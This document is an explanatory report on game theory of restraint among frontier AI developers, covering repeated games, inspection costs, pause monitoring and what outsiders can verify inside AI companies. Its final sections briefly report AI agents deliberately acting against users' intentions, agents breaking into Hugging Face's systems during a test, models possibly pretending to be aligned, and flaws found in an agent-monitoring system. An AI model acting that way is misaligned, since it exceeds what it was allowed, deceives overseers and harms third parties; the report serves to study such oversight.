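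Such mistakes lower both developers' payoffs in the running example. Let δ be 0.9, and suppose that a public alarm, such as an unexplained jump in capability, has a 5 percent chance of going off in periods when both developers keep the norm and a 25 percent chance when one breaks it. If every alarm starts a permanent race, both developers keep the norm until a false alarm ends it, and their discounted average payoff is 2.03 per period instead of 2.5. If they race for only four periods after an alarm, they average 2.30, and neither gains by cheating. Three periods would be too short to deter a violation. When developers have imperfect information, the best punishment is therefore the shortest one that deters violations.

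### What the folk theorem leaves open

The folk theorem holds that sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain any feasible combination of payoffs in which each player gets more than it could secure on its own. In the running example, a developer can always secure 1.0 by racing, so mutual restraint at 2.5 each is one such combination. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin extended the theorem in 1994 to games in which players see only noisy public signals of each other's conduct. Their result requires, roughly, that players with enough observations can tell whether someone has deviated and who it was.

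The theorem does not predict that patient developers will restrain themselves. A permanent race is also an equilibrium, however patient they are, and many lopsided arrangements are equilibria too. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called the large number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". In one lopsided arrangement, one developer might always restrain itself while the other races in every second period, giving them average payoffs of about 1.55 and 2.85 respectively. Both exceed the 1.0 from a race, so even the disadvantaged developer could prefer this arrangement.

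The theorem also does not specify how patient developers must be for a given amount of noise. It covers what becomes possible as δ approaches 1, and a developer that expects the contest to end within a few years may be far from that limit.

### Cooperation in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can show which equilibrium people tend to reach. Subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money, and each game ends at random, with a known chance of another round that serves as δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers, covering 32 different settings, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Most subjects played many games, keeping the same partner throughout each one. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round of a game.

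| Setting | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Even where cooperation could be an equilibrium, only about half of the subjects cooperated, and the rate in the seventh game ranged from 0 to 87 percent across these settings. Risk dominance explains some of this variation. Cooperation is risk dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to follow the grim trigger or to always defect. This test is stricter than the condition δ ≥ 0.32 because it also includes the loss from cooperating alone.

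The running payoffs pass this test once δ reaches 0.42. At δ = 0.9, restraint is the better choice even if a developer thinks there is only a 3 percent chance that its rival is following the grim trigger. At δ = 0.45, the developer must think the chance is at least 43 percent. Restraint therefore requires more trust, as well as better detection, when the contest may end soon.

Experience made a large difference. For payoffs close to those in the running example, raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 percent raises predicted first-round cooperation from 20 to 81 percent among subjects playing their fifteenth game, but only from 49 to 62 percent among those playing their first. Frontier developers are arguably in their first game, since they cannot replay the contest with new rivals to learn what works. But they have expert staff and years to think, and they can talk to each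 other, so the results for inexperienced subjects may understate developers' ability to cooperate. The survey shares authors with the studies that supplied 73 percent of the subjects, but its main results hold in the other researchers' data.

Imperfect information reduces cooperation less in these experiments than the theory might suggest. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) kept the expected payoffs the same and changed only what players could see. The 2015 version of the study divided 206 subjects into three groups and gave each game a 90 percent chance of continuing after every round. One group saw the other player's choices correctly. The other two saw signals of those choices that were wrong 10 percent of the time. Both players could see each signal in one of these groups, while only the recipient could see it in the other.

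| What players saw | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in all rounds | Share of lenient strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual choices | 65% | 46% | 33% |
| Noisy public signals | 73% | 58% | 48% |
| Noisy private signals | 61% | 46% | 51% |

The first two columns cover the last four games of each session. Cooperation was as common with noisy private signals as with perfect information. Theorists had expected private signals to cause the most trouble, because when a player punishes on evidence that only it can see, the other player sees an unprovoked attack and may retaliate.

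The subjects coped with noise by becoming more lenient. They did not always retaliate after one bad signal, and some waited for two or three in a row. This made sense because a grim trigger that reacted to every bad public signal would have preserved only 37 percent of the gain from full cooperation. The strategy estimates are less certain than the cooperation rates, and the rise in leniency from 33 to 51 percent could be due to chance.

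Leniency can make up for only so much noise. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey describes an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama in which subjects received private signals that were correct either 90 or 60 percent of the time. First-round cooperation was 78 percent with the accurate signals and 44 percent with the poor ones. The lower figure is about the rate expected from the survey's data for people who meet only once. Developers may therefore be able to sustain a norm with a rough but mostly reliable picture of each other's conduct, but probably not with signals only slightly better than a coin toss.

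### Why racing is an awkward punishment in AI

Laboratory subjects can retaliate in the next round at little risk to themselves, but developers may be too late to retaliate or may find it too risky. Their response window is the time they have to respond to a discovered violation before the violator's lead becomes decisive. Suppose that, with δ = 0.9, a violator has a 50 percent chance in each period of making its lead permanent, after which it gets 3.2 forever. The calculation is then the same as for a contest with a 50 percent chance of ending, so the required chance of discovery is again 57 percent. If the chance of a permanent lead is above about 65 percent per period, even certain discovery does not deter the violator. A winner that could take more than 3.2 would be even harder to deter.

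Fudenberg and Koh ask how long two firms can hide new models from each other before pacing breaks down. In their model, a firm's capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys a model, which happens after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races can therefore build up a lead for the length of the lag before its rival responds. The longest lag at which pacing holds depends on the effective hazard. The figures below use the earlier two-firm example, with a discount rate of 0.12 and a constant hazard above the safety threshold.

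| Effective hazard per year | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | None |
| 0.06 | 3 years |
| 0.08 | 11 years |
| Above 0.10 | Any length |

These lags are long because profits in the example change slowly. If every rate were ten times as high, the two middle figures would be about 3.6 and 13 months. A developer that keeps its best AI systems inside the company for six months could then undermine a norm in the first case but not in the second. The model also leaves out the possibility that one developer gains a decisive lead, so it probably overstates how much secrecy a norm can survive.

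Retaliation also endangers the developer that retaliates. In Gan's numbers, a second racer raises the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 40 percent. The retaliating developer accepts this because racing restores its chance to share control. But in those numbers control is worth 4 and survival only 1. If survival were worth 5, a developer facing a racing rival would get 3.4 by racing and 3.8 by holding back, so it would hold back. Racing alone would still pay slightly more than mutual restraint, 6.4 against 6.1. The developers would then be in a game of chicken, in which each wants to race while the other holds back. A threat to race in response would not be believable, and a reckless developer could exploit its rival's caution.

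In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat also fails above the upper cutoff (a hazard of 0.10 in the example), where permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Firms there can pace without the threat. The threat matters at intermediate hazards, where racing forever after any departure from pacing can sustain pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to a race.

Developers may abandon even a credible punishment. Once a race has begun, both would gain by returning to restraint, and if they expect to reconcile quickly, they have little to lose by violating the norm. Embrey and colleagues tested this concern in an experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe. Subjects could propose plans to each other before each round, and the experimenters changed the game so that only moderate cooperation could last if subjects were willing to call off punishments. Subjects rarely settled for the moderate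 level, so the temptation to forgive may be weaker than the theory implies. It could be stronger among companies that believe a race might kill people.

More developers make it harder to assign blame. If each of four has a 5 percent chance per period of wrongly appearing to have broken the norm, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one will. If the others respond by racing, they punish everyone, including the companies that kept their word. Stigler took it as a fact that large numbers of firms could not collude. Wolitzky (2022) emphasises in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that cooperation in large groups depends on what people know about each other and which punishments they can use. In an experiment by Duffy and Ochs, which Aoyagi and colleagues discuss, fixed pairs could sustain cooperation, but subjects who changed partners every round within groups of 6 or 14 could not. Frontier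 developers know their rivals by name, so they are better placed than the anonymous subjects, but they would lose part of that advantage if they could observe only the industry's overall pace.

Newcomers are another weak point because they have no record of restraint to protect and may have little to gain from the norm. Suppose that mutual restraint would keep a newcomer in a weak market position worth 1.5 per period, compared with 2.5 for an established developer, and that their other payoffs are the same. At δ = 0.9, the newcomer would keep the norm only if the chance of being caught breaking it were at least 38 percent, compared with 5 percent for the established developer. A company that is running out of money poses a similar problem, since it has little reason to care about payoffs that arrive after it has failed. Established developers could offer newcomers a larger share of the benefits,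 such as access to safety research, but this would reduce their own.

### Milder sanctions

Developers can respond to some violations without racing. Customers can move to a competitor, employees can leave, and other developers can stop sharing safety research or warnings about security threats with the violator. Amodei's account of recruits who prefer responsible companies describes one such sanction. These responses mainly hurt the violator and do not make a catastrophe more likely. Customers and employees can also act without coordination among rivals, whereas a joint refusal to share information may raise antitrust questions.

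Smaller sanctions require better detection. Suppose a discovered violator returns to the norm but loses an amount L in every later period, with a race held in reserve in case it does not return. The required chance of discovery is then

q ≥ (T − C)(1 − δ)/(δL).

A loss of 0.3 per period is a fifth of the 1.5 loss from a permanent race, so the chance of discovery must be five times as high. At δ = 0.9, the required chance rises from 5 to 26 percent. The sanction must also last, which is doubtful when customers care more about a model's quality than about how its developer trained it. A company whose violation gives it the best product may gain customers and staff.

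Sanctions that are costly to the punisher can also leave a group worse off when the evidence is poor. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2012) tested this in long games in which subjects contributed to a common fund and could pay to punish one another. When subjects could see contributions accurately, harsher punishment raised average earnings, even after subtracting the costs of punishing. With imperfect information, an ordinary punishment option lowered earnings even in the long run. A severe option increased cooperation about enough to offset its cost, so subjects earned roughly as much as they would have without punishment.

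## What costly monitoring does to cooperation

The threat of a race deters a developer from cheating only if somebody checks for violations, and checking costs money. The expense is hardest to justify when every developer complies with a norm, because the checks find nothing. Each developer would then rather save the money, but if nobody checks, developers can again cheat without being caught.

### The inspection game

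Game theorists call this problem the inspection game. Suppose a developer can comply with a norm or cheat, and a rival decides at the same time whether to check. Checking lowers the rival's payoff by 1 and always reveals any violation, which lets the rival prevent a loss of 10. The developer gains 2 if it cheats unseen and loses 6 if the rival catches it. The rival's payoff comes first in each cell.

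| | Developer complies | Developer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival checks** | −1, 0 | −1, −6 |
| **Rival does not check** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. A rival that expects compliance does not check, and a developer that expects no check cheats. But a rival that expects cheating does check, and then the developer complies. In equilibrium both choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent:

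- If the developer cheats with probability c, the rival is indifferent when the expected value of a check equals its cost. So 10c = 1, and the developer cheats 10 percent of the time.
- If the rival checks with probability p, the developer is indifferent when 2(1 − p) = 6p. So the rival checks 25 percent of the time.

Doubling the penalty from 6 to 12 would not reduce cheating. The developer would still cheat 10 percent of the time, because that rate depends only on what a check costs the rival and what a discovery is worth to it. If the developer cheated less often, checks would no longer be worth their cost and the rival would stop making them. The higher penalty lets the rival check 14 percent of the time instead of 25, so undetected violations rise from 7.5 to 8.6 percent of periods.

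Checks that cost less or catch more violations reduce cheating. If a check cost 0.5 instead of 1, the developer would cheat 5 percent of the time instead of 10. If a check still cost 1 but caught only half of all violations, cheating would double to 20 percent, and the rival would have to check half the time.

Penalties become useful if the rival can commit to checking. If it publicly binds itself to check slightly more than 25 percent of the time, the developer does best to comply always, and the rival spends about 0.25 per period, compared with an average loss of 1 in the equilibrium without commitment. With the penalty of 12, the rival could promise checks just over 14 percent of the time and spend even less. The promise is hard to keep because the rival might be tempted to quietly stop checking after a run of clean results. Paying an outside inspector in advance, under a contract that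 the rival cannot cancel, would remove that temptation.

### Paying to observe in a repeated game

Developers that deal with each other for a long time can make do with rare checks, because a single discovery can cost a violator many years of mutual restraint. Take the running payoffs T = 3.2, C = 2.5 and R = 1.0, and suppose that a check costs 5, twice what a developer gets from a period of mutual restraint. Each developer checks the other in a share q of periods, and a proven violation starts a permanent race. Neither gains by cheating if

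δq(C − 5q − R) ≥ (T − C)(1 − δ).

The term 5q appears because spending on checks reduces the value of the cooperation that a violator would lose.

| Discount factor | Required share of periods with a check | Average cost per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | No share is enough | None |
| 0.9 | 6.7% | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 0.02 |

Very patient developers can still gain from restraint after paying for these expensive checks. Below a discount factor of about 0.86, however, checks frequent enough to deter cheating cost more than the developers gain from restraint.

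*Communication in repeated games with costly monitoring* (Ben-Porath and Kahneman, 2003) proves a more general result of this kind. Players who can observe each other perfectly at a cost, and who can make public announcements, can come close to full efficiency if they are patient enough, even when the cost is high.

The calculation above assumes that developers make the checks they are supposed to make. *Repeated games with observation costs* (2003) explains that players cannot see whether others have checked, which makes it hard to give anyone a reason to check. Public announcements can help if players can test them. For example, a developer could put a random code in its training records and ask its rival to report the code, which the rival could do only if it had checked the records.

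Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2008), in *The folk theorem for repeated games with observation costs*, study players who can pay each period to see accurately what the others did in the previous one. Players who do not pay receive only imperfect private signals. Simple trigger strategies fail because they give players no reason to pay for information. In the 2004 version of the paper, Miyagawa and colleagues nevertheless prove that patient players can cooperate efficiently at any observation cost and without explicit communication, under a technical condition that roughly requires players' payoffs to be able to vary independently of one another.

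Talks between competitors carry legal risk, so it matters whether developers need to talk in order to cooperate. In *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, Awaya and Krishna (2019) find that communication is necessary for cooperation in their model, where players rely on private signals of each other's conduct. Without communication, the players' patience and the quality of their signals limit how much better they can do than in a single encounter. This is compatible with the result from Miyagawa and colleagues, whose model lets players pay for accurate information about each other's conduct. AI developers are closer to Awaya and Krishna's case as long as nobody can sell them such information.

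Like the folk theorem, these efficiency results hold only for very patient players. A developer that expects the contest to end soon needs more frequent checks, and the cost of those checks may exceed the gain from cooperating.

### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Gan calculates what two countries would have to spend on monitoring to maintain a pause in AI development. They avoid the commitment problem of the inspection game because they pay for monitoring before choosing whether to pause or secretly advance. The intensity of monitoring, m, is the average number of findings per month it would produce against a cheating country. The other country can still respond if a finding arrives within the response window of w months.

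The chance that no finding arrives in time is e^(−mw). A violator gets T in that case, and R if a finding arrives and the other country resumes development. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw))R + e^(−mw)T.

Rearranging this gives a minimum intensity:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

The number ξ measures how tempting a violation is. There is also a maximum, because each country pays ηm for monitoring, where η is the cost per unit of intensity. A country joins only if C − ηm is at least the R it would get from a race, so

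m ≤ (C − R)/η.

An agreement is possible when, for both countries, the minimum rate of findings is no higher than the maximum. With the running payoffs, ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. Gan sets the window at 12 months and η at 27. The minimum is 0.383/12 = 0.032 findings per month and the maximum is 1.5/27 = 0.056, so the agreement can start.

At the minimum monitoring intensity, a secret advance has only a 32 percent chance of discovery within the window. This is enough to deter because discovery reduces the violator's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0, well below the 2.5 from cooperating. But a government that cheats anyway, perhaps because it values a lead more than the model assumes, would escape discovery 68 percent of the time. Even at the maximum intensity it would escape 51 percent of the time, and reducing this to 10 percent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country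 would pay for.

The monitoring cost, like the payoffs, is illustrative. Gan's model also assumes that every finding is true and public, so it leaves out false alarms.

### A response window that shrinks

The longer a pause lasts, the less time a secret programme would need to catch up, even if both countries have complied until then. Their models stay as they are, but they keep installing chips, so a programme that starts later has more computing power. In Gan's baseline, computing power doubles every six months, and the follower, which starts six months behind, would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

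| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. They reach the limit at month 18.9, when the window falls to 0.383/0.056 = 6.9 months. A fixed inspection standard would also become outdated. A system that took ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

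The limit moves when the terms change:

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
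| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement cannot start |

In Gan's model, matched safety research makes cooperation safer by lowering the chance of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10 to 6.8 percent. This raises C to 2.6, so a violation becomes less tempting and each country will pay more for monitoring. With monitoring at half price, the limit of 31.8 comes from the pause's planned length of 36 months, because the leader would restart on schedule before a secret programme could catch up.

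In this model, the window shrinks only as computing power grows, so an agreement that also froze the installation of new chips would keep it open. That would be a much larger concession than a pause in training, because companies use the same chips to serve customers.

These dates depend on the assumption that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the whole pause while the follower cheats still reaches the final capability level first, in month 39.6, so the follower's violation would not be decisive if only the final level mattered.

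When an agreement can hold also depends on the risk of catastrophe. The baseline puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 40 percent, but Gan's simulation of a full-speed race gives 80 percent. At 80 percent, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than resume development in response to a violation, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat to resume becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and an agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In Gan's lower-risk scenario, with a 28 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

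### Near-equal firms in place of countries

Companies at the AI frontier are probably closer to each other than Gan's two countries. Amodei, for example, put Anthropic's lead with the model Mythos at several months. Gan's follower country initially makes 81 percent of its progress by absorbing the leader's knowledge. This gets harder as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. A rival with as much computing power as the leader can rely on its own research and would make up the same lag in 4.4 months. Deterring that rival takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either side would fund at the baseline cost.

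When developers are equally capable, a violator moves ahead immediately, so the response window depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. The table gives the last month in which an agreement between equally capable developers can hold. The figures for cheaper monitoring are calculated from Gan's formula.

| Lead that is decisive | Baseline monitoring cost | Half the baseline cost |
|---|---|---|
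| 6 months of full-speed progress | Never | 10.9 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 19.6 |
| 12 months | 12.4 | 26.2 |

Cheaper monitoring matters more when rivals are nearly equal, because it can decide whether an agreement is possible. The size of the lead needed for a decisive advantage matters just as much, and it may be larger for firms than for states. A company that falls behind can still win back customers with its next model, while a state may fear what a rival could do with a temporary military advantage.

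Inequality between firms can also shorten an agreement. If the leader expected 60 percent of the benefits from a race instead of half, Gan's agreement would end at month 2.9 instead of 18.9. The follower gains less from an agreement that preserves its smaller share, so it is more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring. The follower could therefore prevent an agreement that the leader wants.

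Firms have some cost advantages in monitoring. Companies in the same country can sign enforceable contracts, and employees who move between them may learn about violations. But monitoring can expose trade secrets, and Gan's figure counts only the resources that monitoring uses. He cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. A company that lets a competitor inspect its training methods takes a similar risk. Gan's two limits can still apply to firms if η includes the loss from exposed secrets, but his dates cannot, because nobody has estimated the payoffs or the monitoring cost for real developers.

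### Progress that stays inside the company

A developer can also cheat by not releasing its best models. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, pacing breaks down if the lag before deployment is too long, because a late response cannot undo the violator's lead. If the lag is L years and the rival keeps to the safe speed g throughout, the violator is (1 − g)L years of full-speed work ahead when the rival finds out. Both firms have the same top speed, so the rival cannot close this gap by racing too.

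In the earlier example, g is 0.5 and pacing is worth 14.3 years of current profit. At an effective hazard of 0.06 a year, the value of racing in secret rises with the lag:

| Lag before rivals see a new model | Value of secret racing (years of current profit) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| 1 year | 13.1 |
| 3 years | 14.3 |
| 5 years | 15.4 |

At the three-year limit, the violator is a year and a half ahead when its rival finds out, and for as long as the race continues without a catastrophe, its profits are about 16 percent higher than in an even race.

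Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators. If evaluators shortened the lag in the example from five years to one, a firm would gain less from racing in secret than from pacing. A firm that opened its unreleased work to inspection would give up the option to cheat, but it would gain if its rival did the same and both kept to the safe speed.

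Secrecy may be more valuable than the model implies. In the model, firms gain nothing from an AI system until they deploy it, but a real developer can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research. Disclosure also has a risk that the model leaves out. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that competitors may cut corners on safety when they learn they are almost level.

### Free-riding and the case for a central monitor

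When several developers would benefit from a check, each can wait for another to do it. Suppose three rivals could check the developer in the inspection game, and each gains 10 if any of them discovers cheating. In the symmetric equilibrium, each rival checks only 9 percent of the time. The chance of at least one check is still 25 percent, but cheating rises from 10 to 12 percent.

A monitor acting for all three rivals would value a discovery at 30. Checking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of cheating was above 1 in 30, so cheating would fall to 3.3 percent. If the monitor could commit to checking slightly more than 25 percent of the time, it could deter cheating altogether. A central monitor could also avoid duplicated work, because it would need only four inspections to cover four developers, instead of the 12 needed if they all inspected one another.

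Ben-Porath and Kahneman's earlier paper, *Communication in repeated games with private monitoring*, offers an intermediate solution. If players can announce what they have seen, patient players can cooperate efficiently as long as at least two others observe each of them. Four developers would need eight inspections. With two observers, the group can compare their reports, whereas a single observer could lie without being contradicted.

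Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, examine a closely related problem among firms that agree to tell each other about security breaches. All of them benefit from sharing, but a firm that discloses a breach can lose customers and market value, so each would rather keep quiet. An independent monitor publishes a rating of each firm's honesty. With probability α, it gives a bad rating to a firm that conceals information, and with probability ε, it wrongly gives one to an honest firm. The paper shows that sufficiently patient firms can sustain nearly full disclosure despite errors in the ratings. They can also do so without a monitor if they have a platform for sharing their suspicions.

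Separate public ratings allow cheaper punishments than a race. In Naghizadeh and Liu's example with two firms, when only one gets a bad rating, that firm loses future benefits and the other gains them. If the two firms count equally and disclosure costs a firm L, the amount that must change hands is

L/(α − ε).

If disclosure costs 1, a monitor that catches 80 percent of concealment and wrongly accuses 5 percent of honest firms requires a transfer of 1.33. If those rates are 60 and 30 percent, the required transfer rises to 3.33. A mistaken rating is unfair to the firm that receives it, but the transfer leaves the two firms' combined wealth unchanged, whereas a race started by mistake would hurt both. AI developers could make the transfer by charging a developer with a bad rating a larger share of the monitor's budget.

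A central monitor may hesitate to report violations if the companies it inspects also pay for it, and its mistakes mislead every developer at once. Naghizadeh and Liu assume an honest monitor, so their result does not show that developers could create one.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

Developers could also save money by checking less once a rival has proved reliable. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as this decision to monitor a partner less. The paper simulates 100 players who meet in pairs for an average of 50 rounds and tend to copy strategies that score higher. Each player scores 1 per round when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. In most of the simulations, each check on the partner's last move subtracts 0.25 from the checking player's score.

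Some players always cooperate, and some always defect. Others use tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move and requires a check every round. A trusting player starts with tit-for-tat, but after three cooperative rounds it checks only a quarter of the time. If it finds a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently. The simulation also includes an exploiter, which cooperates until its partner trusts it and then always defects.

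Two trusting players each check about 15 times in 50 rounds instead of every round, which raises their average payoff from 0.75 to 0.93 per round. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust was the most successful strategy at intermediate monitoring costs, and making it available raised cooperation at every cost tested. Trust had little effect in an assurance game without errors, where many players cooperated unconditionally and never checked. So if developers are in an assurance game, lower monitoring costs may matter less than in a prisoner's dilemma.

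Trust also helped when players sometimes defected by mistake. A tit-for-tat player sees every mistake and retaliates, while a trusting player does not check every move and so misses some mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust helped most when 2 to 3 percent of moves were mistakes.

Too much trust makes exploitation attractive. Suppose that defecting against a cooperator pays 2, the highest value in the model. The payoff formulas then give these totals over 50 rounds against a trusting partner:

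| How often the trusting partner checks | Trusting player's total | Exploiter's total |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of rounds | 46.3 | 10.3 |
| 4% of rounds | 48.8 | 44.9 |

When players check a quarter of rounds, an exploiter lasts about four rounds before being caught. When they check 4 percent, it lasts about 21 rounds and earns almost as much as an honest player. In the simulations, reducing checks to this level lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but raised it in the assurance game. Perret and colleagues fixed the rate of checking in advance, so players could not learn to check more often after being exploited.

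*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to people who use AI systems and the companies that make them. In its model, safe systems become widespread when the penalty for an unsafe system exceeds the extra cost of making it safe and when users can check occasionally without too much burden. Penalties work better here than in the inspection game because regulators impose them even on companies whose users never check.

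Both models spread the stakes evenly over many rounds, so an exploiter gains only a few rounds' worth of extra payoff before it is discovered. But a frontier developer could follow a safety norm for years, earn its rivals' trust and then cheat in the period when a lead is most likely to become permanent. Rivals that had reduced their checks would need to increase them again as that period approached.

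## What outsiders can check inside an AI developer

A developer that wants to check its rivals more closely must know what to look for, which depends on the norm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares six rules for slowing a frontier developer, most of them from the AI Futures Project, and lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each one. A rival would need the same information.

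| Rule | What the developer must do | What an outsider must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Give minimum shares of computing power to customers and to safety research (70 and 25 percent in one example) | How the developer classifies its computing power, and the safety research it publishes |
| Safety floor | Move computing power from customers to safety research | The same |
| Pause, customers only | Use all computing power to serve customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
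| Pause with safety research | Stop capability research and give its share to safety research | That capability research has stopped and that the safety share goes to safety research |
| Research-model lag | Use only older models for capability research (nine months old in one example) | Which model capability research uses |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the chance of catastrophe below a limit (1 percent a month in one example) | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

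Norms on testing and security, which the table leaves out, also require access to test results and to the systems that protect a model.

### Computing power and its uses

Total computing power is the easiest item to observe, because it requires chips, data centres and a lot of electricity. Gan cites earlier research for the claims that outsiders can detect it, monitor it and tell whether it is being used for training or for serving customers. Large purchases also become public. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing power. Exact figures are harder to get. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers information about its computing power and training commercially sensitive.

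A developer's total computing power is also a poor guide to how fast it is moving. Under Gan's usual assumptions (half of computing power goes to capability research, and the total doubles every six months), a developer that starts a year late has four times the computing power it had a year earlier. It can follow the full-speed path at the same pace with one-eighth of its total. An outsider who confirmed that seven-eighths of its chips were doing something other than capability research therefore could not conclude that it had slowed down.

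Misclassifying a small share of a developer's computing power can hide a large increase in capability research. The compute floors in the table leave 5 percent for that research. If a developer secretly moved another 5 percent there from the safety share, it would still appear to be using 25 percent for safety, but its capability research would have twice the computing power. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as in one of Gan's examples, that research would go 41 percent faster.

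Honest classification is also difficult, since the same work, such as debugging a training run, can make a model both safer and more capable. Published safety research shows that some work took place, but not how much computing power it used. OpenAI once pledged at least 20 percent of its computing power to safety, and Jan Leike, a former safety researcher, claimed that it had not kept the pledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Altman responded in 2024 by reaffirming the pledge. Outsiders had little evidence beyond these two statements to judge whether OpenAI had kept it.

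### Training runs and internal models

To check a limit on training, an assessor needs the developer's code, training data and checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different stages of training). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses AI models, has proposed a standard that would give assessors about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

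Records of one training run cannot rule out another run that the developer did not mention. An assessor could look for hidden runs by comparing the developer's total computing power with what its known projects use, but it would need access to the whole company's accounts. These are also the records rivals would most like to copy. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that the same information can be both crucial intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

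Models that a developer uses only internally leave even fewer traces outside. Outsiders would need internal logs to check, for example, whether Anthropic kept its promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve its successors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did, however, give METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The METR report assessed the risk from these models, which is different from checking whether a company had kept a promise about them.

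Sometimes a developer has made no commitment for outsiders to check. A critic quoted by thezvi says that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", a supplement to its main safety framework, contains no binding provisions on internal use.

### Test results and security

Developers already publish many test results, but they choose which ones. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, yet *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

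Rivals can run some tests themselves. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. The exercise exposed few secrets, but it left out unreleased models, and OpenAI had launched a newer model, GPT-5, by the time the results appeared. A good result can also be misleading, for example if a model is only pretending to be aligned. Anthropic expects its outside evaluators to be able to recognise when a test has failed in such ways.

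Security is harder to judge from documents, so assessors try to break in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an OpenAI product and found two vulnerabilities. The testers at first thought nobody could exploit them and learned otherwise only after further work, so a shorter test could have missed the problem.

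Such checks also go out of date. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI later said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Both exercises concerned the security of AI agents, so they revealed little about how well OpenAI protects its model weights from theft.

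A risk ceiling limits the monthly risk of catastrophe, but no test measures that risk, so assessors have to estimate it from all the other evidence. If one assessor puts it at 0.5 percent and another at 2 percent, they will disagree about whether a developer has kept to a 1 percent ceiling.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood. Their report shows how much a small team can learn in a short time and how much the team depends on the company's cooperation.

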